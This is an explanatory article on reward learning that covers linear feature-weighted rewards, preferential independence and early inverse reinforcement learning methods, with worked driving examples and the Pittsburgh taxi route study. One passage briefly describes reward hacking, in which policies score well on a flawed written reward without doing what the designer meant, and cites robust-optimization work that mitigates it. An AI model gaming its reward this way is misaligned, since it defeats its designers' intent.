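# Learning reward functions from demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards, and the assumption that reward is linear

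## Rewards as weighted sums of features

Reward learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what a machine should aim for from evidence about what people want. The older practice is for an engineer to write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Good reward functions are hard to write. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, report that even experts commonly arrive at their rewards by trial and error, and that the results still contain redundant terms and rank behaviours differently from how people would.

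So researchers turned to learning rewards from evidence. A person can demonstrate the behaviour, choose between two behaviours, or write a reward that the machine treats as evidence of what the person wants rather than as its exact objective. In each case, the learner needs a set of candidate rewards to search. For much of the period since 2000, that set consisted of weighted sums of features that a designer had already picked, so the machine learned only the weights. Some papers from 2026 still make this assumption, while others use neural networks to avoid it.

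### A car on a two-lane road

Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process. For a car on a two-lane road, the state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including the car's speed, its lane, the gap to the car ahead and whether the road is wet. The actions are to speed up, brake or change lane. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for each state and action. For example, braking is less reliable on a wet road. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

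A reward function r and a discount factor γ complete the process. The reward function gives each state a number, with higher numbers for better states, and the discount factor, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Some papers don't use discounting. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) fixes the number of time steps and adds up the rewards.

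A policy specifies the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Following it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, written ξ. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward, while reward learning infers the reward from evidence of what somebody wants.

### What a weighted sum rules out

A feature is a number that one can compute from a state, such as speed in km/h or the gap ahead in metres. Stack the features into a vector φ(s), and a linear reward is

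r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

with one fixed weight per feature. Suppose each extra km/h carries a weight of 0.1 and each extra metre of gap a weight of 0.2. Then 2 km/h of speed makes up for the loss of one metre of gap, and it does so at 30 km/h and at 130, in sunshine, in fog and outside a school. An engineer who finds this absurd can't cure it with better weights, because any choice of weights fixes some constant rate of exchange. (The overall scale is a different matter. As Shi and Knox point out, only the direction of the weight vector counts: double every weight and every ranking of trajectories stays as it was.)

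A weighted sum also leaves no room for one feature to change what another is worth, except where the designer has built that interaction into φ. Here is a small case where this bites. A driver's true reward is:

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | +1 | −5 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 |

Let the features be "fast" and "wet", each either 1 or 0, and include a constant term. Slow driving should score 0 on both dry and wet roads, so the constant and the weight on "wet" must both be 0. Fast driving on a dry road should score +1, so the weight on "fast" must be +1. These three cases determine all the parameters, so fast driving on a wet road scores +1 instead of the intended −5.

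This error can change which speed the reward favors, not just how large the reward is. When the driver picks a speed, the road is already wet or dry, so the "wet" term adds the same amount to both options and doesn't affect the choice. Only the sign of the weight on "fast" matters, so the best speed is the same in all weathers, whatever the weights.

Someone who notices this problem can fix it by adding the product feature fast × wet, which equals 1 only when both hold, with a weight of −6. Fast driving in the wet then scores 1 + 0 − 6 = −5, and the other three combinations keep their scores. The reward is still linear in the sense that a learning algorithm needs, because it's still a weighted sum of the entries of φ. All the nonlinearity is in φ, and a person had to think of including it. Shi and Knox report that Ng and Russell, who founded the field's formal study in 2000, defended linear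 rewards partly because a weighted sum keeps the computation feasible and the features themselves can be nonlinear.

### Linearity is empty until someone limits the features

With enough features, the assumption that reward is linear no longer restricts which state rewards can be represented. Each state can have its own indicator feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, with a weight equal to the state's reward. The weighted sum then reproduces any state reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a paper on inferring a player's reward from play, makes the same point in a remark. With one indicator for each pair of moves, every reward satisfies the paper's linearity assumption, but this requires as many features as there are pairs.

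Assuming that the reward is linear therefore restricts it only if the features are few and chosen in advance. Dividing the road into 10 speeds, 2 lanes, 50 gaps and 2 surfaces gives 2,000 states. With one indicator feature per state, there are 2,000 weights, and knowing the reward at 80 km/h with a 30-metre gap does not constrain the reward with a 31-metre gap. With four well-chosen features, there are only four weights, and each observation gives information about the reward in every state. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* says the linear assumption makes learning faster because a single interaction can carry more information about the reward.

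The linear assumption restricts the reward even when the features are unknown. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arranges rewards that change over time as a matrix, with one column per time step. If every column is a weighted sum of the same few features, the matrix has low rank, meaning that its columns all lie in a low-dimensional subspace. One can then search for a low-rank matrix directly, which is easier than searching for features and weights together. If the features are known, only the weights need to be found.

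Researchers who adopt the restriction today tend to give practical reasons. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses policies that score well on a flawed written reward without doing what its designer meant. It trains policies against the worst candidate for the true reward within an uncertainty set, and assuming linearity in known features reduces that set to a set of weights. The paper also argues that a weighted sum of interpretable features naturally approximates the reward in many real tasks. Such a reward does seem interpretable to the extent that people understand the features. The claim about real tasks is less convincing, because it holds for tasks where somebody has already found good features, which takes most of the effort.

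### Three assumptions that travel together

A paper that calls its reward linear has often assumed three things: that someone has supplied the features, that they combine by a weighted sum, and that the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. The algebra makes them easy to run together. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn by asking people to compare behaviours, each state earns w·φ(s), and adding over the trajectory gives

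R(ξ) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is just the running total of each feature. (Discounting changes nothing here: weight the state t steps ahead by γ to the power t and the w still comes out in front.) One weight vector scores a moment and a whole journey alike.

A method can drop any one of these assumptions and keep the others, though. *Asking Smarter Questions* still assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features and that it adds up over time, but allows the features to be supplied by a designer, learned, or produced by a large language model from a description of the task.

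Shi and Knox keep the weighted sum but allow features that are not sums over time steps. They start from ordinary driving objectives and ask why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time" and "drive safely" becomes "minimise collisions". They then use trip duration in seconds as a measure of time, and peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as a proxy for collisions. Trip duration adds up over time steps, but peak acceleration does not, because two equally hard stops have the same peak as one. A reward that is linear in peak acceleration is therefore not a sum of rewards for separate moments, unless the state also includes the highest acceleration so far.

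Mehta and Losey instead use a neural network to represent the reward. In the standard model they describe, a robot arm attaching a leg to a chair is given features such as the angle of the leg and only has to learn their weights. They object that a robot new to the factory floor may have no feature for chair legs. Their network therefore reads the state directly, and they add its outputs over the states of the trajectory. This removes the given features and the weighted sum but keeps the assumption that reward is additive over time. That assumption also has limits, since some goals can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for single steps.

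### When preferences fit a sum

Decision analysts asked whether people's preferences fit a sum long before anyone tried to learn rewards. Their answer depends on a condition called preferential independence. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, explains it for a pair of attributes, which reward learners call features. The pair is preferentially independent of the other attributes if the trade-offs between the two do not depend on the levels of the others.

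Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the theorem, for which they cite Debreu's work of 1960 and Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. With three or more attributes, a person's preferences have an additive form

v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

if and only if every subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the remaining ones. Two attributes need an extra condition on trade-offs. The theorem also presupposes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Independence of this kind is one of the three situations that Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, the online edition of the 1960 paper, treats with a single piece of geometry.

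The wet road example fails the test because the preference between fast and slow reverses with the surface. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making) gives another example, a diner who wants red wine with beef and white with fish. It also shows that the condition can fail across time. Someone who likes pizza better than steak may still prefer pizza today and steak tomorrow to pizza on both days, and steak today and pizza tomorrow to steak on both. If today's meal and tomorrow's are two attributes, no sum of their values can represent these preferences. Adding rewards over time therefore assumes the same kind of independence as adding features.

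Bouyssou and Pirlot note that many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes and would make variety an attribute if the diner values it. This is good advice, and it works the same way as adding the product feature. But it is a weak defence of additivity, because an additive model can fit any preference if it is given enough extra attributes, such as the indicator features.

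The theorem also doesn't justify making reward a weighted sum of the raw attributes. It guarantees only a sum of curves, one for each attribute. Smith and Dyer give an example in which a person values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is the quality of life, l its length in years, and u(c) the worth of yearly consumption. Trade-offs between any two of these don't depend on the third, so an additive form exists, and taking logarithms gives ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c). But an analyst who asks about quality in isolation, and wants to know what level is halfway between 0.2 and 1, will naturally hear 0.6, whereas the midpoint in the correct additive form is about 0.447. Doing the same for the other attributes leads to a weighted sum of q, √l and u(c), which can rank lives wrongly.

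A reward learner can't always take logarithms to get a sum. A logarithm preserves the order of outcomes but not the differences in value between them, and a Markov decision process uses those differences whenever it averages over chance or adds over time. For uncertain outcomes, Keeney adds the condition that preferences among gambles on one attribute do not depend on the levels of the others. Even then, with three or more attributes, the utility function is either a sum or a particular product form, and preferential independence alone doesn't decide between them. Keeney considers these the workable forms for about four or more attributes, and says they may be good approximations even where the conditions hold only roughly.

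### Demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards as choices

A set of candidate rewards is half of what a learner needs. The other half is a model of how a person's behaviour depends on the reward, since otherwise no behaviour counts as evidence for one reward over another. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one model for many kinds of evidence. It treats whatever the person did as a choice c from a set of options C, and uses a "grounding" function ψ to translate each option into a trajectory whose reward one can evaluate. The probability of the choice is then

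P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option leads to a spread of possible trajectories, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

In this model, called Boltzmann-rational choice, better options are exponentially more likely, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. On the wet road, where driving slowly scores 0 and driving fast scores −5, a driver with β = 1 goes slowly 99.3% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 does so 62% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows without limit, the person never errs, so each choice becomes a strict constraint on the reward. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula by assuming that people settle for an expected reward a set amount below the optimum. Of all the choice patterns with that expected reward, the formula gives the most random one.

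The three main kinds of evidence differ in C, the set of options the person chose from. In a comparison, C contains the two trajectories shown, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. In a demonstration, C is the implicit set of all trajectories the person could have produced. With a written reward, C is the set of rewards the designer might have written, and ψ maps each to the behaviour it would cause in the environment the designer had in mind. A designer is then more likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour in that environment, but the reward may not be right in others.

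When different kinds of feedback are all treated as evidence about the same reward, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities and applying Bayes' rule, provided the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. It can also work out which kind of feedback to ask for next. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative while little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

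The weak point in learning from demonstrations is that the learner has to guess the option set. If someone never exceeds 90 km/h because their rental car can't go faster, a learner that includes 120 km/h among the options will mistake them for someone who dislikes speed. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The formula works with any reward function, linear or not. With a linear one, the exponent is β times w·φ(ξ), so choices alone cannot distinguish a reliable person with small weights from an erratic one with large weights. The formula can also be used to work out what a learner without the product feature would infer about the driver in the table. If β = 1 and the driver chooses a speed afresh each day without affecting the weather, the driver goes fast on 73.1% of dry days and 0.7% of wet ones. The learner's only usable weight is the one on "fast", so its best fit matches the overall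 share of fast days. If half the days are wet, that share is 36.9% and the fitted weight is −0.54, so the driver seems to dislike speed. If one day in ten is wet, the same driver with the same reward goes fast on 65.9% of days, and the fitted weight is +0.66, so the driver seems to enjoy speed.

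## Demonstrations explained by given features, 2000–2008

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. The example of the driver who seemed to dislike speed in a wet climate and enjoy it in a dry one was a small case of this. Researchers developed the basic methods between 2000 and 2008, and in most of them a designer supplied the features.

A program could also copy a driver directly by learning which action she takes in each state. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call this behavioural cloning and list lack of robustness as its weakness, because the program learns from few states and performs worse when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) points out that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward still applies and the learner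 can use it to compute a new policy.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave it a mathematical form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their easiest case, the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy π. "Expert" is the field's word for anyone who gives demonstrations.

A policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would improve on it. When rewards depend only on the state, the present reward is the same whatever the driver does now, so only the future matters. For every state s and every other action a,

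Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from s′ onwards under π. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive this in a few lines from the standard conditions for an optimal policy.

V depends on the unknown rewards, but in a simple way. Put the rewards of all the states into a vector R and the transition probabilities under π into a matrix P_π. Then V = R + γP_πV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and the condition becomes

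(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

The learner knows everything to the left of R, so these are linear inequalities in the rewards. One useless solution is to set R to zero everywhere. Every way of driving is equally good under this reward, so both sides of each inequality are zero and the inequalities hold whatever the driver did.

Many other rewards also satisfy the inequalities. If a road has only two states, right lane and left lane, and a driver always moves to the right lane and stays there, the inequalities reduce to r(right) ≥ r(left). This holds for rewards of 1 and 0, of 100 and 99, and of −5 and −6. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. Their heuristic is to look for the reward that satisfies the inequalities and most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

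The program maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap in future value between the observed action and the next best one. Multiplying the reward by ten would multiply every gap by ten, so the program also caps the size of rewards. A penalty on their absolute values favours rewards that are zero in most states. All of this can be written with linear expressions, so standard software can solve it efficiently as a linear program.

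On the two-lane road with a cap of 1 and a small penalty, the linear program returns +1 for the right lane and −1 for the left, whether the driver hates the left lane or barely minds it. The reward explains the behaviour well, but the cap determines how strong the preference appears.

A table with one reward per state doesn't work when the states are continuous, so Ng and Russell approximate the reward by a weighted sum of features. Shi and Knox attribute this choice partly to computation, and the algebra supports that reason. If Vᵢ is the value the policy would have if feature i were itself the reward, then the policy's value is V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ. Each optimality condition is therefore still a linear inequality, now with one unknown per feature instead of one per state, and linear programming still works. A continuous space has infinitely many such conditions, so the program can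 only check a sample of states. If the reward were nonlinear in its parameters, the inequalities would be nonlinear too, and a linear program solver could not handle them.

According to slides from the University of Toronto, the method assumes that the expert is optimal, and the learner usually sees only traces of behaviour instead of a full policy. With few features, an imperfect driver's behaviour may not be optimal under any reward except trivial ones like zero.

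### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pursued the smaller goal of finding a policy that does about as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, whether or not the learner identifies that reward. They remark that they can drive competently but don't believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

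They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1, that the true reward is w·φ(s), and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The expert tries to maximise this reward but need not succeed. The value of a policy, its expected discounted reward, is then

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

As with a single trajectory, the weights w factor out of the policy's value, leaving μ(π), the vector of feature expectations, which holds the expected discounted total of each feature. The policy's value for any w can then be computed from μ(π). This factorization uses three assumptions that usually appear together, namely that the features are given, that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and that rewards add up over time.

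Suppose that the two features are "in the right lane" and "too close to the car ahead", and that γ = 0.9, so a feature that always equals 1 totals 10. The expert has μ = (8, 1) and the learner has (6, 2). The difference in their values is w·(2, −1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of w times the length of (2, −1), which is √5 or about 2.24. Weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 have a length of at most 1, so the learner's value is within 2.24 of the expert's under any reward that Abbeel and Ng allow. (The bound is a little generous. The worst allowed weights put everything on the right lane, and the gap is then 2.)

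Bringing the two vectors closer together shrinks the bound for all weights at once. If the vectors are equal, the learner does exactly as well as the expert whatever the expert's weights w are, so a perfect match provides no information about w.

To find a matching policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and learning to act on it:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
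2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance τ.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Here is how this could go on the example road, where the starting policy has μ = (6, 2).

| Round | Weight on right lane | Weight on too close | Expert's margin | μ of the best policy for these weights |
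|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.45 | 2.24 | (10, 3) |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.97 | 1.46 | (7, 0) |
| 3 | – | – | 0 | – |

The first guess rewards the right lane so much that the learner never leaves it, even when this means tailgating. The second guess therefore punishes tailgating more heavily, and the learner spends less time in the right lane to avoid it. After that, no weights make the expert score higher than all three policies. A learner that chooses randomly before each journey, using the (10, 3) policy a third of the time and the (7, 0) policy otherwise, averages exactly (8, 1).

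This learner matches the expert on average but never drives like the expert on any given day. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that, instead of choosing a policy at random, a person can look through the policies and pick an acceptable one. With k features, the person has to inspect at most k + 1 policies, because a mixture of that many can always match the expert on average.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points, with the expert's μ as one group and those of the learner's policies as the other. Abbeel and Ng also describe a projection method that doesn't need a support vector machine solver. It keeps a running mixture of the policies and sets the weights to point from that mixture's μ towards the expert's.

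### What the guarantees promise

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a number of rounds of order

k ÷ ((1 − γ)²τ²) × log(k ÷ ((1 − γ)τ))

because each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed proportion. With two features, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, the formula in the proof gives about 1,060 rounds. The example needed two, so this is very much a worst case.

The learner must also estimate the expert's μ from recordings. To come within τ of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

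m ≥ 2k ÷ (τ(1 − γ))² × log(2k ÷ δ)

demonstrations. With the same numbers and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,750 demonstrations. The formula contains the number of features and leaves out the number of states, so a road with a million states needs no more demonstrations than a road with ten, if two features describe the reward on both. Giving each of 2,000 states its own indicator feature removes this advantage, and the bound rises to about 4.5 million.

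The features may also be slightly wrong. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is whatever the features miss, and let ‖ε‖∞ be its largest absolute value in any state. Abbeel and Ng state that the learned policy is then at most O(‖ε‖∞) worse than the expert's, and describe this as graceful degradation.

How gracefully performance degrades depends on the constant hidden by the O. For example, the driver earns +1 for going fast in the dry, −5 for going fast in the wet and 0 for going slowly. Half the days are wet, and the driver goes fast only on dry ones. A learner that goes fast only on wet days matches the driver's totals for "fast" and "wet" exactly, but it averages −2.5 per step while the driver averages 0.5.

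The best weighted sum of "fast", "wet" and a constant misses the true reward by 1.5 in each of the four situations, so ‖ε‖∞ = 1.5. Relative to that weighted sum, the driver can gain up to 1.5 per step and the learner can lose up to 1.5, so the gap is at most 3, and here it is exactly 3. Over a whole journey it adds up to 2‖ε‖∞ ÷ (1 − γ), which is 30 when γ = 0.9 and 300 when γ = 0.99. The loop would probably do better than this worst case. If "fast" has a nonzero weight, the best policy is to drive always fast or always slowly, and a coin flip between these two matches the driver's totals and averages −1 per step. It still imitates the driver poorly, because it doesn't adjust its speed to the rain as the driver does.

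### Gridworld and highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, in which 30% of moves sent the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and gave the learner one indicator feature per region. About a tenth of the regions had a reward. The learner nearly matched the expert's performance after a few demonstrations.

They compared it with three ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, and it needed far more demonstrations. The other two used a single pattern of actions in each region and never reached the expert's level, because no policy that simple could. A learner that knew in advance which regions had nonzero rewards needed even fewer demonstrations than the standard version.

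These results support learning a compact reward rather than copying actions. They don't test whether rewards are linear, because Abbeel and Ng generated the true reward as a weighted sum of the same 64 features they gave the learner.

In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove on a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The learner received 15 features: five for the car's lane or side of the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The styles included a "nice" one, which avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and a "nasty" one, which hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

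The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in all five cases. The nice driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learner spent 60.4%, and the learner almost never crashed. The match was looser for the nasty driver, who split the time about equally between the middle and right lanes. The learner spent 32% of the time in the middle lane and 58% in the right. The learned weights also mostly make sense. Collisions have a negative weight in the nice style and a large positive weight in the nasty style. Nobody had written down a true reward for these drives, so Abbeel and Ng could judge success only by watching the driving and comparing feature totals.

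The best-known early application was to helicopters. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the learned reward to train a real remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

Abbeel and Ng call the linear assumption fairly unrestrictive if the features are rich enough, but their bound on the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features. They also name nonlinear rewards and constructing features automatically as important problems for later work.

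### Beating every other path by a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) note in *Maximum Margin Planning* that a learner that matches the expert's features must perform well for every linear reward at once. They dropped this requirement, along with the assumption that the expert has a reward. Their learner only has to produce paths like the expert's, including on maps the expert has never navigated.

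In their setting, a map is a grid of cells, each with features such as colour in a satellite image, and the teacher draws a path across it. The learner looks for weights such that, for every other path,

w·φ(teacher's path) ≥ w·φ(other path) + L(other path)

where L measures how different the other path is, for example by counting the cells that it visits and the teacher's path doesn't. A path that strays a little has to score slightly worse than the teacher's, and a path that strays a lot has to score much worse. The zero reward no longer satisfies the conditions, because it gives every path the same score. A teacher is seldom consistent enough to satisfy every inequality, so the method allows violations and charges a penalty for them.

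There are too many paths to check one by one, but the learner needs only the path with the highest score once L is added, and an ordinary route planner can find it. The learner then changes w in proportion to the teacher's feature totals minus that path's. Each path's score is linear in w, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so the whole objective is convex in w. Repeating these updates therefore approaches the best weights without getting stuck at worse ones.

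Ratliff and colleagues trained the system on single paths drawn over satellite images. A path along a road taught it to follow roads elsewhere on the map, and a path through trees taught it to stay under cover. On laser data from a helicopter sweep, the learned routes usually stayed on roads and avoided buildings and grass. A classifier that predicted the next step directly produced poor routes. So did a cost map fitted to regions that a trainer had labelled by hand, even though the trainer had already seen the new method's cost maps. The trainer evidently found it easier to recognise bad ground than to judge how long a detour was worth taking to avoid it.

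The method can also use features beyond those it is given. Ratliff and colleagues mention that it could directly incorporate kernels, a standard way of adding implicit nonlinear features. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006), the learner constructs new features as it trains by fitting simple classifiers or regressions.

Inconsistent demonstrations remain a difficulty. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative. The person may have made mistakes, or may have seen something that is missing from the planner's map. A model that assigns probabilities to behaviour can treat such a demonstration as unlikely instead of impossible.

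### Priors in place of features

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability. They assumed that in state s the expert chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(α · Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures confidence in the expert's ability. This is Boltzmann-rational choice applied to one action at a time. They multiplied the probabilities of the observed actions by a prior, a distribution over rewards based on what seemed plausible beforehand, to get the posterior.

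The method infers a table with one reward per state, which can represent any state reward, so the reward doesn't need to be linear in a set of features. The prior limits the candidates instead. If most states probably have no reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian or Gaussian prior, which concentrates near zero. For a planning task with a few valuable goals, they suggest a prior with peaks at low and high rewards.

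They also tried a prior that connects the rewards of neighbouring states. In an adventure game, two states may differ only in whether a door is locked, which makes no difference once the player has the treasure. An Ising prior, which physicists use to model neighbouring magnets, can express such connections. It recovered rewards significantly better in these games than priors that treated each state separately. Designing it required knowledge of the game, so a person still had to supply the structure, in the form of a prior.

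For a fixed policy, value is still linear in the table of rewards, V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, because rewards add up over time. Ramachandran and Amir use this linearity twice. It implies that averaging a policy's value over all candidate rewards gives the same result as computing its value under the average reward. To act well, a learner can therefore plan with the average reward and ignore the rest of the posterior.

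It also reduces the computation needed to estimate the average. The PolicyWalk algorithm moves through the space of rewards in small steps, sampling as it goes. As long as the best policy stays the same, each new set of values is a linear function of the rewards. When another action becomes better than the current one, a few steps of replanning are usually enough.

In Bayesian terms, the linear program from 2000 returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, because the posterior often has several peaks and its highest point may represent it badly.

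In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method estimated the true rewards more closely and produced better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The simulated experts were deliberately imperfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. This makes the comparison realistic but also favors the method that allows for mistakes.

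Estimating one unknown per state is difficult in a large problem, and for a long time this kind of sampling could not handle continuous spaces. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its algorithm as the first of this kind for continuous spaces, and reports that it scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete ones.

### The least committed distribution over paths

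Feature matching left an ambiguity of its own. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates it with a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match these totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles until it reaches both totals.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues resolve this by choosing the most random distribution over paths that matches f, the average feature totals of the demonstrations. They measure randomness by entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), and maximise it while requiring that the probabilities sum to 1 and that the expected features, Σ P(ξ)φ(ξ), equal f.

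The derivation is short. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, c to the first and a vector w to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero:

−log P(ξ) − 1 + c + w·φ(ξ) = 0

So log P(ξ) equals w·φ(ξ) plus a constant, and therefore

P(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) ÷ Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all paths. The multipliers play the part of reward weights. The result is Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, where the options are whole trajectories.

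To find w, the learner maximises the probability of the demonstrations. Their average log-probability is L(w) = w·f − log Z(w), and its gradient is

∇L(w) = f − Σ P(ξ)φ(ξ)

This is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals that the model currently expects. If people cross fewer bridges than the model expects, the weight on bridges falls. At the maximum the two totals are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. L is concave when actions have certain outcomes, so following the gradient uphill can't end at an inferior peak. (Later work passes the same difference back through a neural network, which removes the weighted sum and this guarantee with it.)

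Suppose there are two routes to the airport and one has a bridge. The driver takes the bridge on 3 trips out of 10. With w = 0 the model predicts 5 out of 10, so the gradient is −0.2 and w falls until the model also predicts 3, at w = −0.85. If a third route with no bridge is added to the model's map, the same behaviour gives a weight of only −0.15, because the bridge route now has two alternatives instead of one. The size of the learned weight therefore depends on which routes the model assumes the driver considered. The model also gives the two bridge-free routes 35% each, even if the driver has never used one of them, because no feature distinguishes them.

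Maximum entropy determines which distribution over paths to use, given the features, but it doesn't always determine the weights. A feature with the same total on every path can have any weight without changing the probabilities.

The sum Z(w) runs over an enormous number of paths, but an algorithm can compute it without listing them because rewards add up over time. The exponential of a sum is a product of one factor per step, so the algorithm can work backwards from the destination and combine the factors state by state. It then works forwards to compute the expected number of visits to each state under the model. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the exact calculation is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

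Choosing among whole paths also makes equally good routes equally likely, which choosing one action at a time may not do. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road, the driver in Ramachandran and Amir's model has two equally good actions at the first junction. The separate route therefore gets a probability of 50%, and the two that share a road get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, the best route can even be less likely than a worse one because it passes more junctions.

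### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips.

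The reward used 22 features, which counted the miles a route covered on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the times it went straight or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. Every model had to predict a driver's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
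| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest path under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum entropy model also gave the real routes a higher average log-probability (−6.85) than the action-by-action model did (−7.91). Ziebart and colleagues report that its advantage is statistically significant on every measure. To save time, they trained it on a restricted set of reasonably good paths instead of all possible paths, so the learned weights depend partly on which paths they included.

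The best model beats the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points of distance and the nearest competing IRL method by about one, so most of the improvement comes from learning weights at all. The learned weights are also easy to interpret. Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights for every kind of turn and road into seconds, scaling them so that interstate driving corresponded to 65 miles per hour. Each additional road segment, for instance, added a penalty of 1.4 seconds regardless of its length, which discourages routes made of many short roads.

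The study compares ways of fitting weights more than it tests whether reward is a weighted sum. It included no model with a nonlinear reward, and its features described roads but not the conditions on them. There was evidence that those conditions affect route choice. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same researchers asked 21 students to choose between familiar routes at six times, including rush hour, midnight and just after snowfall. For one pair of endpoints, only 6 students chose the same route every time.

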